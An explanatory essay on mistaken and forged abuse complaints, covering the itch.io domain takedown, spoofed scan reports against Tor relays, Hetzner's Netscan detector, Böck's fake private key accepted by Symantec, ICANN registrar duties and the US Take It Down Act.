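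itch.io considered moving to a new domain but chose to wait because of the complications for outside services, according to OpenCritic's *Funko Reportedly Calls Mom Of Itch.Io Founder After Taking Website Down*. Warren reports that the site seemed to be back at around 7 a.m. Eastern, after five hours. TechPowerUp puts the outage at about eight. Some visitors may have waited longer than others, since computers store DNS answers for a while and don't notice a correction at once.

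itch.io and its developers lost several hours of sales. Just days earlier, the site had also begun letting people use their itch.io addresses as usernames on the social network Bluesky. Those users got an "invalid handle" error until the domain returned.

Corcoran guesses that nobody at iwantmyname closed the ticket and that an automatic system disabled the domain after a set number of days, which would explain the delay. Warren writes that the domain pointed to addresses itch.io did not own, which is slightly puzzling because a domain on hold normally leads to no address at all. Registries, not registrars, set status codes that begin with "server", so iwantmyname may have acted through the registry.

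### Who was to blame

Funko said that a partner had found a page "imitating the Funko Fusion development website" and had asked for only that page to be removed. GamingOnLinux's *Funko issue a statement about the itchio take down* (2024) criticizes the statement for lacking even a basic apology.

BrandShield's chief executive, Yoav Keren, also said that his company had reported one address, not the whole domain. He called the outage "a decision made by the service providers". According to Keren, the software detects potential threats, and a team of security specialists and lawyers then decides what to do. If so, a person approved the report that itch.io attributed to "trash 'AI Powered'" software.

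Corcoran blamed both companies, but blamed BrandShield more. He suspected that it had set its software to remove every unauthorised use of Funko's brand, and that it had alleged phishing because that was likely to get a stronger reaction than an ordinary copyright complaint.

The registrar's account is known mostly secondhand. Techdirt quotes an explanation, apparently from iwantmyname, that the domain came back "after the registrant finally responded to our notice". Corcoran says he had responded days earlier. According to Slashdot, the registrar's owner later told Corcoran that they had disabled the domain because his reply never arrived. Both men may be telling the truth if the email was lost.

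Funko and BrandShield may well have asked for the removal of only one page, but that does not explain why the report alleged phishing. The suspicion had some basis, since phishing pages often imitate official sites. But neither company said in its statement that the page asked for a password or money, and a phisher has little reason to send visitors to the real site.

Nobody has shown that the report was malicious. Corcoran called BrandShield "the malicious actor", but he had no proof that it knew the page was harmless. The OECD's incident monitor classifies the case in *AI Error Causes Itch.io Domain Takedown* (2024) as harm from a false positive, meaning that the software mistook something harmless for a threat. That may be right, though it doesn't explain why BrandShield's staff let the report through. On the available evidence, the report was mislabelled rather than a deliberate lie.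 But a liar could have sent the same report, and the registrar would have had no way to tell the difference.

Linode's response suggests that the outage was avoidable. Linode had received the same accusation and the same reply from Corcoran, and it closed the case. iwantmyname apparently took the lack of a reply as a reason to disable the domain. A second message to Corcoran would probably have prevented this, and checking the reported page, which had been gone for five days, might have too.

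### Hurricane Electric and the question of intent

Five months earlier, a phishing complaint had taken down the domain of Hurricane Electric, a company that carries traffic between other networks. Its registrar, Network Solutions, put he.net on hold on 4 July 2024, a public holiday in the United States. Fishler (2024), a senior director at Hurricane Electric, wrote to a mailing list for network operators that the cause was a single complaint about a page that only displayed information about another domain.

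The registration record for he.net was last changed at 11:06 a.m. Eastern time (15:06 UTC) that day, probably when Network Solutions set the hold. At 3:31 p.m. Fishler was still asking the list for a contact at Network Solutions, and he said that executives had been calling and emailing for hours. Ullrich writes that the problem took several hours to resolve and that customers had routing trouble in the meantime, because Hurricane Electric identified its network equipment by names ending in he.net.

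The company has had the domain since 1995, and anyone who glanced at the page should have doubted the complaint. As with itch.io, the hold came when it was hard to reach anyone who could lift it. A registrar that disables domains at night and on holidays needs staff who can restore them at those times.

According to Ullrich, Hurricane Electric said someone had reported the page "maliciously or accidentally". The company evidently did not know which, so this isn't a proven case of a false report either. Proof that someone lied to a registrar is hard to find, partly because registrars and hosts usually handle complaints privately.

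There is better evidence of deception in complaints to hosts. For example, the company that had copied Mike Burgersburg's articles accused his Substack newsletter of plagiarism. Forged network traffic can also lead an honest complainant to report an innocent server.

### What ICANN requires

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, accredits registrars and sets duties for them by contract. On 5 April 2024 it tightened those contracts. They now require registrars to act against what they call DNS abuse. ICANN lists five forms:

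- malware;
- botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers;
- phishing;
- pharming, which secretly redirects people from a genuine site to a fake one;
- spam, if it is used to spread any of the other four.

A registrar that has "actionable evidence" of such abuse must act promptly to stop or disrupt it. Domain Name Wire says the evidence must be enough for a "reasonable determination" that someone is using the domain for abuse. For phishing, this might include a screenshot, the identity of the people or company targeted, and the full URL of the page that collects victims' information. The contracts define "prompt" only loosely, through examples, so ICANN has some freedom to decide whether a registrar was too slow.

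Trademark and copyright disputes usually fall outside this duty, as the registrar NiceNIC points out. So do general allegations of fraud without evidence of DNS abuse. A complaint that a fan page misuses Funko's brand would therefore not normally oblige a registrar to act, but a well-supported phishing complaint would. This gives an accuser a reason to call a brand dispute phishing, whether or not BrandShield had that in mind.

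It isn't clear what evidence BrandShield gave iwantmyname. It could truthfully have supplied a screenshot, Funko's name and the page's address, but it would have had no sign that the page collected information from visitors. A registrar could ask everyone who reports a suspected phishing page what information the page collects, and look more closely if the answer is none.

ICANN also tells registrars to consider collateral damage, particularly when someone misuses a legitimate domain without its owner's knowledge, according to guidance quoted in tldrisk's *Domain Abuse*. itch.io would fit that description fairly well even if the fan page had been real phishing, because a user made the page and the company removed it after the complaint. Disabling the domain of a shop with thousands of sellers to stop one page would be hard to justify under this guidance, unless the shop refused to help.

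ICANN's new rules cover generic endings such as .com and .net, so they applied to he.net. They did not directly apply to iwantmyname's decision about itch.io, because .io is a country code, assigned to the British Indian Ocean Territory. But a registrar may well use one procedure for all its domains.

ICANN seems to accept milder measures than suspension. Its enforcement figures for June 2025 to May 2026 include a category for cases in which the registrar asked its customer or a reseller to act (ICANN, 2026). ICANN closed an average of 11.3 phishing cases a month because the registrar had suspended the domain, and 3.7 because the registrar lacked actionable evidence. These figures cover only cases that reached ICANN, so they are weak evidence of how registrars treat the far larger number of complaints they receive directly.

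A registrar can also get into trouble for asking too many questions. In 2025 ICANN sent a breach notice to WebNic, a Malaysian registrar, over domains apparently used to steal access to people's cryptocurrency. *Registrar shamed for alleged crypto abuse neglect* (Murphy, 2025) reports that ICANN accused WebNic of acting slowly, often only after ICANN got involved, and of repeatedly asking for more evidence. WebNic may have deserved the warning, but a cautious registrar could conclude that disabling a domain is safer than asking for more evidence.

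### The case for quick suspension

People who report phishing in good faith have a strong argument for speed, because more visitors may lose their money every hour that a fake bank page stays up. According to Help Net Security's *The assembly line behind 1.5 million malicious domains* (2026), researchers found about 1.5 million malicious domains in the first five months of 2026, each flagged by at least five security scanners. Attackers had registered nearly nine in ten of them specifically for malicious use. Almost a third of those were detected within a week of registration, so a registrar that gives every customer several days to reply may leave a domain up for much of the time it is useful to the attacker. The article concludes that faster takedowns at the leading registrars could remove a large share of these domains.

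Registrars also receive many complaints. NiceNIC (2026) counted 28,713 in its report for October 2026, or more than 900 a day if they all arrived that month. Its staff cannot investigate each one at length, and asking the customer would rarely help when an attacker registered the domain for phishing.

A customer's assurance that a page is gone may also be false. IT Brew's *Phishing site ‘suspended’?* describes a campaign that used 248 domains to impersonate 189 American financial institutions. It showed first-time visitors a fake bank login and returning visitors a notice that the account had been suspended, so anyone who checked a site a second time would think the problem was solved. This weakens the suggestion that iwantmyname could simply have looked at the fan page, because it would have had to look from a different network address and preferably ask Linode whether the page was gone.

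But the figures on malicious domains also support treating some domains more carefully. Slightly more than one in ten, or at least 150,000, belonged to legitimate owners whose sites attackers had taken over. Suspending one of these domains stops the attack but also takes the victim's site offline. The median age of domains registered by attackers was about two months when scanners first detected them, while itch.io had been running for eleven years and he.net had existed for nearly 29. An old domain can still be malicious, since attackers can take over an old site or buy an old domain. But a registrar could suspend a week-old domain within hours on good evidence and phone the owner of an eleven-year-old one first. Complaints about long-established domains are probably rare enough for registrars to make these calls.

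A mistaken complaint could soon harm more than the reported domain. ICANN is working on a policy under which evidence of abuse on one domain could lead a registrar to investigate the customer's other domains. This makes sense against attackers, who often register domains in bulk. An investigation does not by itself harm an innocent customer, but a registrar that has already misjudged the first domain may be biased when it examines the rest. Realtime Register, a registrar in the working group, wants the policy to include strong checks and balances.

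Ullrich recommends that domain owners give their registrar working contact details and use separate domains for separate purposes, so that they can still communicate if they lose one. He likes to keep all his domains with one registrar for convenience, but concedes that this may backfire in a dispute. If Corcoran's account is right, working contact details were not enough to save itch.io, because he received the complaint and answered it.

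## Forged technical evidence: the suspended Tor relays and the fake certificate key

The complaint against itch.io rested on somebody's opinion that a fan page was phishing, which anyone could have disputed after looking at the page. Many abuse reports to hosting companies instead contain only times and IP addresses copied from a log. These reports look more reliable, but an attacker may have faked some of what the log recorded. In October and November 2024, someone made computers in the Tor anonymity network appear to be probing strangers' machines, and several hosts cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. In 2017, a company revoked a website's security certificate because of a fake key that a researcher had made.

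### How a packet can carry a false sender address

Computers send data over the internet in small packets, each carrying the addresses of its sender and its destination. IP spoofing, which means putting a false sender address on a packet, works because routers need only the destination to pass the packet along, much as the post office delivers a letter with somebody else's return address.

Spoofing is of limited use because most services need a conversation. Web pages, email and remote logins generally run over TCP, a protocol in which two computers exchange three packets before anything else happens:

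1. The caller sends a SYN packet, which asks to open a connection.
2. The recipient replies with a packet containing a number that outsiders cannot easily predict.
3. The caller confirms that number in a third packet, and the connection is open.

The recipient sends its reply to the address on the first packet. If that address is false, the reply goes to an innocent computer, and the forger never sees the number it contains. There are 2^32 possible numbers, or about 4.3 billion, so a blind guess hardly ever works.

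A completed connection is therefore fairly good evidence that the caller really uses the address it gave, but a SYN packet alone proves almost nothing about who sent it. Even a completed connection can mislead, because someone who controls a network along the route could intercept the reply, and criminals who have taken over a computer can connect from its real address without the owner's knowledge.

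Companies still act on SYN packets, with some reason, because they are often the first sign of a scan. In a scan, someone tries many computers to find out which ones accept connections. A scanner wants the replies, so he normally has to use an address where he can receive them. This reasoning fails if the sender only wants to provoke complaints, because he doesn't need the replies and can use a false address.

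### The attack on the Tor network

Tor hides who is visiting a website by passing encrypted traffic through several computers, called relays, which are often run by volunteers. Only the last one, the exit relay, contacts the website. The others exchange traffic with Tor users and other relays, so they have no reason to try to log in to strangers' computers. A few servers called directory authorities maintain the list of relays.

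According to the Tor Project's account, *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), the directory authorities began to receive complaints on 20 October 2024 that their servers were scanning other networks. By the end of the month, relay operators and the Tor Project's own administrators were receiving them too. Someone was sending SYN packets with forged source addresses belonging to Tor machines, mainly non-exit relays. The recipients' security software logged the packets and automatically complained to the companies hosting those addresses, including the large European providers Hetzner and OVH. The Tor Project believes the attacker wanted to get the addresses onto blocklists.

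One of the operators was Pierre Bourdon, a software engineer in Zürich. Hetzner had forwarded him a complaint, and at first he found nothing in his logs to support it. Then he noticed that all four of his machines with Tor relays were receiving a trickle of replies from computers they had never contacted. The owner of a spoofed address should expect this, since the replies to the forged packets go to him. On 29 October, in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?*, Bourdon asked other operators whether he was "just going crazy" or they were seeing the same thing.

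Two operators' experiences supported this explanation. One had eleven addresses at Hetzner and ran Tor relays on three of them. Only those three drew complaints. If the three addresses had been picked at random, the chance of getting exactly the three relays would have been 1 in 165. The complaints were therefore linked to Tor, but a fault in the Tor software could also have caused them. The other operator had blocked all traffic from his server to the complainant's network on 30 October, but a later complaint accused the server of contacting that network on 3 November. If his block was working, the packets must have come from somewhere else.

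Andrew Morris, founder of the cybersecurity firm GreyNoise, worked with others to trace the source of the spoofed scans. In a message reposted as *Someone is attacking Tor right now*, he urged hosts to ignore scanning complaints about a list of Tor addresses until the source was found. On 7 November the Tor Project's community team lead announced that they had identified the source and shut it down. His announcement, *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* (gus, 2024), credits Morris and anonymous contributors but does not name the attacker or the network.

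The shutdown may not have ended the attack completely. One operator replied that his systems were still receiving packets with forged Tor addresses. On 10 November, an operator in the same mailing-list thread reported that the attack was continuing. Roger Dingledine, one of Tor's founders, suggested that it might have stopped for some addresses but not for others. Many complaints that arrived after 7 November were probably just delayed, because hosts were still working through a backlog.

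Nobody has established who was responsible. OCCRP's *Unknown Hackers Crashed the Darknet During the US Election* reports that the attackers boasted on a blog that they were punishing people who sell child abuse material. Morris did not believe this and guessed that they wanted to make Tor unusable around the American election on 5 November. Steven Murdoch, a professor of security engineering at University College London, saw little reason for anyone trying to manipulate that election to attack Tor, since the United States does not have the kind of internet censorship that people use Tor to get around.

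The Tor Project says that only a few relays went offline for a while and that the attack did not affect Tor users. The same spokesman, Gustavo Gus, later gave OCCRP a higher figure of between 50 and 150 relays temporarily shut down, which is still a small share of a network with thousands. The headline's claim that the attack "crashed" the darknet seems exaggerated, and the article gives no example of a user who could not connect. The Tor Project wants to reassure its users, but it also has the best view of the network. Some operators were more concerned. One pointed out that most operators do not read the mailing list, so nobody there knew how many relays had disappeared, and that a forged address should have had no effect.

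### Three packets and nine packets

Some of the complaints rested on very little evidence. Jonathan Proulx, who works on computing infrastructure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, received one whose log contained only three SYN packets. He did not see why anyone would bother to complain about so few, given how many real scans hit his network all the time. Another operator received a complaint about nine connection attempts over two days.

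Other complaints may have claimed more than their senders could know. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024) says that all the notices accused relays of repeated failed logins. But a login can fail only after a connection has opened, and a forger who never sees the replies can hardly open one. The complainants' software may have labelled every connection request as a login attempt. A host could have tested such a complaint by asking whether any connection had been completed.

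Operators also noticed that some logs listed targets whose addresses began with 192.168. These are private addresses for use inside a home or office, and a packet cannot reach them directly over the internet. One operator took this as proof of incompetence, and another wondered whether the complainant was attacking itself. A more innocent explanation is that many networks translate public addresses into private ones at the border, so a log kept inside the network may show the translated address. Either way, the host should have asked about the addresses.

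Much of the reporting came from one company, WatchDogCyberDefense. Bourdon asked a mailing list for network operators to treat its reports as spam. *A plea to ignore abuse reports from "watchdogcyberdefense.com"* (Corallo, 2024) quotes his account that the company had written to him for advice and claimed to have logged 1.3 billion attacks in 24 hours. The company also said it looked up each source address in a database of known malware, but that would not show whether someone else had forged the address. SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* reports that the company has since started working on a way to identify spoofed addresses.

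The company apparently believed its own complaints, so they were not deliberately false. One operator remarked that an attacker didn't need to forge packets if he could invent a log and send it to the host, which is true for a single complaint. But a host that investigates the sender may find a history of lies. Forged packets can lead several unconnected companies to complain honestly, and their complaints look like independent confirmation even though they all have the same source.

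Automatic complaints also make true complaints harder to find. Matt Corallo, who answered Bourdon's plea, wrote that many networks send automatic complaints based on poor criteria and that large hosts get too many to investigate. He now discards complaints from any network that does not reply when he asks for more information, which he says has removed nearly all the useless ones. The rule would not catch a mistaken complainant who replies, but it gives companies that send automatic complaints a reason to employ someone to answer questions.

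### What different hosts did

The hosts reacted very differently to complaints that seem to have been similar. Operators described their experiences in Bourdon's thread, in replies to the 7 November announcement, and in a further exchange with Palmer (2024), in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?*.

| Host | What it did, according to its customers |
|---|---|
| Hetzner | Forwarded complaints, and told Bourdon that it did not usually act on reports of this kind |
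| Vultr | Closed four tickets after the operator explained the attack |
| OVH | Did not answer an operator who replied to four complaints, but left his relays running |
| IONOS | Locked an account with about ten servers, of which two were back by 8 November |
| DataClub | Shut down a relay without writing to its owner |
| An unnamed data centre | Disconnected a server without notice and left it offline for about 72 hours |

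These are customers' accounts, and the complaints may not have been the only reason in every case. The IONOS customer said she rented about 13 servers at one euro a month, which might have looked suspicious. Another operator claimed in Bourdon's thread (2024) that OVH always disables a server after 21 to 30 days of complaints, even if the customer answers them. If he is right, the OVH customer in the table may have been lucky that the attack ended when it did. Osservatorio Nessuno writes that hosts usually take servers down after a few notices, mostly without appeal, but Hetzner and Vultr evidently did not do this.

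The server in the unnamed data centre belonged to an operator who had been offline for only six hours in the previous six months. The data centre disconnected the server's power cable and blocked both its main address and the relay's. The operator found out three days later, from an automatic notice that his relay was unreachable. A friend had to travel to the building, where the staff at first refused to reconnect the cable because the operator had allegedly abused their network. They seemed to change their minds after the operator sent them the relay operators' discussion.

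Only the host could make the most useful check, which was whether the packets in a complaint had ever left the customer's server. All of the server's traffic passes through the host's equipment. The host may not keep records detailed enough to check past traffic, but it can watch the server for a day or two. If new complaints arrive while nothing suspicious leaves the server, someone else is sending the packets. One operator offered to let Hetzner monitor his traffic in this way. An operator can also log his own traffic, but a guilty customer could edit the log before sending it.

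Some operators made things worse because they could not prove their innocence. One panicked and reinstalled his relay. Another advised people with unfriendly hosts to say that the server might have malware and that they were looking into it, since hosts hear this all the time. He may have been right, in which case an innocent customer could do better with a false confession than with the truth. But if new complaints then arrive, the host has the customer's own statement that the server might have been infected.

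Morris proposed what was more or less a blanket exemption for Tor. That suited an emergency, but it would be risky as a permanent rule, because someone could break into a relay, or run one, and scan other networks from it, knowing that hosts would ignore the complaints.

### Filtering forged addresses at the source

A forged packet is easy to detect on the network where it starts. A hosting company knows which addresses it has given to each customer and can discard outgoing packets that carry any other sender address. A large carrier further along the route cannot do this, because it handles packets from all over the internet. Engineers have recommended filtering at the source since 1998, in the guideline BCP 38.

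One relay operator wrote that most data centres now block outgoing packets with forged source addresses, but the attack needs only one that doesn't. Dingledine explained that the attacker just has to find a provider that lets its users "pretend to be anybody anywhere on the internet". Such providers were supposed to have vanished decades ago. One reason they survive is probably that filtering mainly protects other people's addresses from forgery and leaves the host's own addresses no safer.

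Neither the owner of a forged address nor his host can make a distant network install a filter. But the company that receives the packets can detect a forged address by answering the SYN packet and waiting to see whether the caller completes the connection. It could then send automatic complaints only about completed connections. Some real scans would go unreported, since many scanners stop as soon as they know that a computer has replied, but this seems acceptable when the complaint is about three packets.

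### Earlier attacks on intrusion prevention

Researchers had demonstrated a similar weakness 18 years earlier. Intrusion-prevention systems inspect the traffic entering a network and block whatever matches the patterns, or signatures, of known attacks. A computer worm can spread while someone writes a signature for it by hand, so researchers were developing systems that would recognise a new worm, write its signature and block it automatically.

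Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, demonstrated that an attacker could manipulate a system that generates attack signatures automatically so that it blocked the network it was meant to protect. They called this an "allergy attack". The attacker only has to get the system to classify something harmless as a threat, so he does not have to overwhelm the network himself. They noted that machine learning researchers had already discussed the general problem, but said they had not seen anyone demonstrate its practical impact on a real intrusion-prevention system.

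Chung and Mok (2007) devised two attacks that work even if every new signature is tested against a sample of normal traffic and rejected when it would block some of it. They argued that this obvious remedy fails when normal traffic has certain common characteristics. They also proposed a measure of the damage based on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links between them.

Some machines in the Tor attack mattered much more than others. A host that blocked one relay removed only that relay from Tor. But according to the Tor Project's statement, some hosts blocked the addresses of directory authorities, which could cause innocent relays on those hosts' networks to drop off Tor's list of relays. The attacker targeted the authorities first. In an allergy attack, the system that receives the misleading traffic also does the blocking, so one company can fix the fault. In the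 Tor case, WatchDogCyberDefense received the packets and IONOS locked the account, and each could assume that the other had checked.

### Real scans that somebody else provoked

A host may blame the wrong person even if it confirms that the packets left the customer's server. Hetzner's own detector, Netscan, looks for scans leaving its network. It emails the customer, and Hetzner may block the address if the customer does not respond in time.

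*Advisory* (2026), published on the relay operators' mailing list in March, warns that outsiders can set off Hetzner's detector. Many ordinary services contact other computers at a stranger's request, so a stranger may be able to get an innocent server to contact a suspicious set of addresses. Nothing is forged in this case, because the server really sent the packets. The problem came to light when network outages made parts of the internet unreachable and the detector flagged customers whose servers were still trying to reach those parts.

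According to the advisory, Hetzner says it blocks an address only after "manual verification". But checking whether the packets came from the server will confirm that they did. Hetzner should ask why the server sent them, and it probably needs the customer's explanation to find out.

Hetzner received a report of the problem on 4 January. On 28 January it replied that customers were responsible for dealing with it, and it did not answer when asked how. In February it objected that nobody could exploit the weakness with forged addresses, though the report had never claimed that anyone could. The advisory came out on 1 March, before Hetzner had said what it would do.

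Relays are particularly likely to set off the detector because they have to contact many other relays to work. Christian Kujau received a report about his relay that listed roughly 500 entries over five minutes, nearly all of them connections to other Tor machines. Kujau (2026) says he blocked his relay's traffic to two groups of Tor relays so that he had something to show Hetzner. Another operator told him not to, since every relay should be able to reach every other. A third, Ralph Seichter, said he had answered such reports for more than a year by explaining that this was normal Tor traffic, and Hetzner had accepted the answer every time. He first checks that the reported addresses belong to known Tor machines. Hetzner could run the same check before sending a report, since the list of relays is public.

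The deadline for resolving an abuse report can be a bigger problem than the report itself. On 24 December, the operator who started the thread *Alleged Netscan Hetzner* received a warning that Hetzner might block his address if he did not resolve the matter by the 27th. He understood that the staff were on leave until the 29th, and the link for an automatic check did not work. Hurricane Electric had a similar problem when its registrar put its domain on hold on the Fourth of July holiday.

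### The forged key that Symantec accepted

A website's certificate helps a browser check that it is talking to the real site. The certificate links the site's name to a public key, and the site proves it is genuine by using the matching private key, which its owner must keep secret. Anyone who obtains the private key may be able to impersonate the site, so the certificate authority that issued the certificate must then revoke it.

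Private keys do leak. In *Leaked private keys and revocations based on fake private keys*, Böck mentions that Spotify and Cisco had included keys for valid certificates in their applications. In July 2017, the Baseline Requirements, rules agreed between browser makers and certificate authorities, gave the authorities 24 hours to revoke a certificate after a key compromise. According to earlier research by Böck, cited by SecurityWeek, the authorities often missed this deadline but eventually revoked the certificates. A short deadline makes sense because someone may already be using the key, but it leaves little time to check whether the key is real.

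Hanno Böck, a security researcher, tested how carefully certificate authorities checked reports of leaked private keys. In *How I tricked Symantec with a Fake Private Key* (2017), he describes registering two domains under a hidden identity and ordering free test certificates for them from Symantec and Comodo, which he calls the biggest authorities. He then made a fake private key for each domain and reported both keys as leaked, along with some real leaked keys he had found.

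Comodo replied that there was something wrong with the key. Symantec told Böck that it had revoked all the certificates he had reported, including the one for his test domain. He had tested only his own domains, so he did no harm, but he thinks Symantec would very likely have revoked other people's certificates on the same kind of evidence. Browsers that notice a revoked certificate may refuse to open the site, although Böck says revocation does not work very well in practice.

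Symantec also explained itself badly to its supposed customer. It first wrote that it could not process the order, then mentioned a cancellation request. When Böck asked as the domain's owner what had happened, Symantec told him that a "log check" had found the private key to be compromised. By then he had already told Symantec, under his real name, that something was wrong with the key. A real customer would not have known there was a file to examine, so could not have pointed out that it was fake.

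In a response quoted by Lifehacker, Symantec admitted a gap in how it matched public and private keys, said it had immediately corrected the procedure, and promised to review how it communicates with certificate owners. Böck made only one attempt at each company, so his test doesn't show how often either made such mistakes. But his success with Symantec shows that its procedure did not reliably include the necessary check.

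### What a proper check of a private key involves

Böck's certificates used RSA, a common cryptographic system. An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two primes, p and q. A private key file usually contains N as well, together with p, q and some other values. Anyone can multiply p and q to get N, but working out p and q from a sufficiently large N would take far too long.

A naive check compares N in the certificate with N in the supposed private key. A match doesn't prove the key is real, because N is public and anyone can copy it into a file. Suppose, with unrealistically small numbers, that the certificate contains N = 3233. A forger writes a file with N = 3233, p = 47 and q = 59. The check finds 3233 in both places and passes the file. But p × q must equal N, and 47 × 59 is 2773, so the file can't be the private key. In the real key, p and q are 53 and 61.

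Böck describes two checks that work. The first is to confirm that the values in the private key are consistent with each other, in particular that p times q equals N, and then to compare the public part with the certificate. Both steps are needed, since a valid key for another website would pass the consistency test. The second check is to sign a random message with the supposed private key and verify the signature with the public key in the certificate. A valid signature shows that the file works as the private key, whatever else it contains.

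Correct instructions were surprisingly hard to find. Böck searched for ways to check whether a private key matches a certificate, and almost all the guides he found described the naive comparison. One of them came from Comodo, whose staff evidently knew that this check was inadequate. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a function whose name suggested that it checked private keys, but it compared only the public parts. The documentation listed this limitation under "BUGS".

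One reader objected, in the comments on *How I tricked Symantec with a Fake Private Key*, that many of these guides were for administrators who had mixed up their own files. For them, comparing N is enough, because nobody is trying to deceive them. Böck replied that people will rely on whatever a security company publishes, so it should be safe by default. Both points are reasonable. The comparison works well for catching accidental mix-ups, but Symantec made the mistake of using it, or something like it, on a file from a stranger. The operator of another matching tool commented that he had changed it to perform the full check.

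Another commenter suggested that anyone reporting a leaked key should sign the revocation request with that key. A computer could then verify the signature and revoke the certificate within minutes, without anyone judging the report. Owners who had lost their key would still need a slower procedure in which people checked their identity. Böck replied that ACME, a protocol for managing certificates automatically, already allowed revocation requests to be signed this way, although he thought only the certificate authority Let's Encrypt supported this method at the time.

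### What mathematical proof leaves open

A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a log of SYN packets. Anyone whose network does not filter outgoing traffic can forge the packets, and the recipient cannot tell by looking at them. Nobody knows how to forge a signature for a properly chosen key. The accuser also does not have to be trustworthy, so Symantec could have judged a report by its signature alone, even if it came from an anonymous stranger.

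A signature shows only that the signer had the private key. It doesn't show whether the signer is the owner, a thief or someone who found the key in a public file. The certificate authority should also choose the message to be signed, because otherwise a stranger could submit an old signature that the owner made for another purpose.

For revocation, this gap hardly matters. If a stranger can use the key, it is unsafe and the certificate should be revoked, however the stranger got it. A thief could therefore take a competitor's website offline by stealing its key and reporting the theft. The owner would suffer an outage, but Symantec would be right to revoke the certificate, and the owner would need a new key anyway. The thief would also lose the chance to use the key secretly, which would usually be more useful to him.

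Other accusations depend on facts that a signature cannot prove. If WatchDogCyberDefense had signed every log it sent to Hetzner, the signatures would have proved that the logs came from the company and had not been altered on the way, but the sender addresses in them would still have been forged. A signed record that names an AI agent would have the same weakness if the system that signed it had copied the agent's name from an unverified message. In the Tor case, the customer's host could check its own outgoing traffic to see whether the packets had come from the customer's server. In the Netscan cases, the packets really had left the customer's server, so the host would also have to find out who had asked the server to send them.

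## Two laws on fast removal: the US Take It Down Act and the EU Digital Services Act

In most of the cases so far, the company that received a complaint chose how long to spend checking it. Two recent laws limit that choice. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies to explain a removal to the user and consider an objection, but it sets no deadline in hours.

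### What the Take It Down Act requires

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a US crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real images. Section 3 gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing them. This requirement covers public websites and apps that mainly carry their users' material, and sites that regularly publish these images. It exempts email, broadband providers and most sites that choose their own content.

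A removal request must be in writing and contain four things:

- the signature of the person shown, or of someone authorised to act for them;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform decide;
- contact details.

The sender of a notice doesn't have to swear to any of this or prove their identity. Even a DMCA notice requires a statement, under penalty of perjury, that the sender is authorized to act for the copyright owner.

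The platform must remove the image "as soon as possible, but not later than 48 hours" after receiving a valid request. Within the same period, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The victim does not have to report each copy, according to National Law Review's *What Platforms Need to Know About Compliance* (2026), which restates the government's guide for businesses. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists the duty to find and remove copies among the points that remain uncertain.

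Section 3 has no counter-notice process for uploaders. It does not require the platform to tell the uploader about a removal or to restore the image, and it sets no penalty for a requester who lies. It protects the platform from claims over removing an image in good faith when the facts made unlawful publication apparent, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duties, including against non-profits. The FTC (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. Reed Smith, a law firm, thinks a single complaint would establish a violation if it showed that someone had sent a valid request and the image was still up.

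### The case for 48 hours

The Take It Down Act grew partly out of a case at a Texas school. *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?* (Greeno, 2025) describes how someone used AI to turn innocent social media pictures of girls into pornographic ones and sent them to classmates on Snapchat. The girls lived in fear, and their parents felt helpless. Software has made this kind of abuse easy. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), an article by victims' lawyers in Legal 500, repeats other sources' figures of 483 million downloads for "nudify" apps, which produce fake nude pictures from ordinary photos, and 1.2 million children depicted in sexual deepfakes in 2025.

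Victims also fear that the images will come up whenever anyone searches for their name, which could affect their education, work and relationships. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, written by someone who has studied AI-generated child abuse material for several years, describes this fear and argues that the removal process could do a lot of good despite serious objections to how Congress wrote it.

The strongest argument for a short deadline is that a platform can restore a picture it removed wrongly, but cannot make people forget a picture they have seen or delete the copies they saved. A copyright owner who waits two weeks, by contrast, may lose some income, which a court can award later.

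The same argument explains why Congress might not have wanted to copy the counter-notice from section 512 of the DMCA. Under that procedure, if the uploader objected, a teenager would have to go to federal court within three weeks to keep a fake nude of herself offline. A platform could instead offer an appeal that doesn't delay the removal. It would keep the image down while an employee reviews the uploader's objection, and restore it only if the objection is convincing.

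### What a platform can check in two days

A platform that receives a request has to answer three questions. The first is whether the picture is intimate, which a reviewer can usually tell by looking. According to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026), an ordinary swimsuit photo probably wouldn't qualify. Commentators disagree about underwear. A Techdirt writer thinks lingerie pictures fall outside the definition, while lawyers writing in Legal 500 think pictures of someone in underwear fall within it.

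The second question is whether the request comes from the person in the picture or someone acting for them. A signature doesn't prove this, and the FTC wants platforms to accept requests from people without accounts, so the platform may have no earlier record to check against. The third question is whether the person in the picture consented to publication, which often only the people involved know. ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026) mentions claims that the person later withdrew consent, or that the publisher went beyond what the person had agreed to.

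The Act does not clearly explain how much checking a platform must do. ZwillGen, a law firm, describes two readings of a "valid" request. On the first, a request is valid if it contains the four required items, so a platform would have to comply even if the request was false. On the second, the image must actually be non-consensual, so the platform must make some judgement about the facts. ZwillGen notes that the protection for good-faith removals fits badly with the first reading, because it depends on facts that make the unlawful publication apparent. A platform that only checks the form might therefore lack that protection in a doubtful case.

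Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) observes that the removal process may also cover images that are not a crime to publish. To convict someone of publishing an image of an adult, prosecutors must show, among other things, that it was not a matter of public concern. Section 3, which sets out the removal process, does not include this condition. If a newspaper's readers posted a picture that proves a politician's misconduct, the politician could ask the platform to remove it even though posting it was not a crime.

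To limit this problem, the hosting company Pressable may ask requesters to confirm that they do not believe the image is being shared for journalism, commentary, satire or political speech. Someone willing to lie about consent will probably lie about this too, but an honest politician might hesitate. The Act does not require this statement, so Pressable could get into legal trouble if it refused an otherwise complete request for lacking it.

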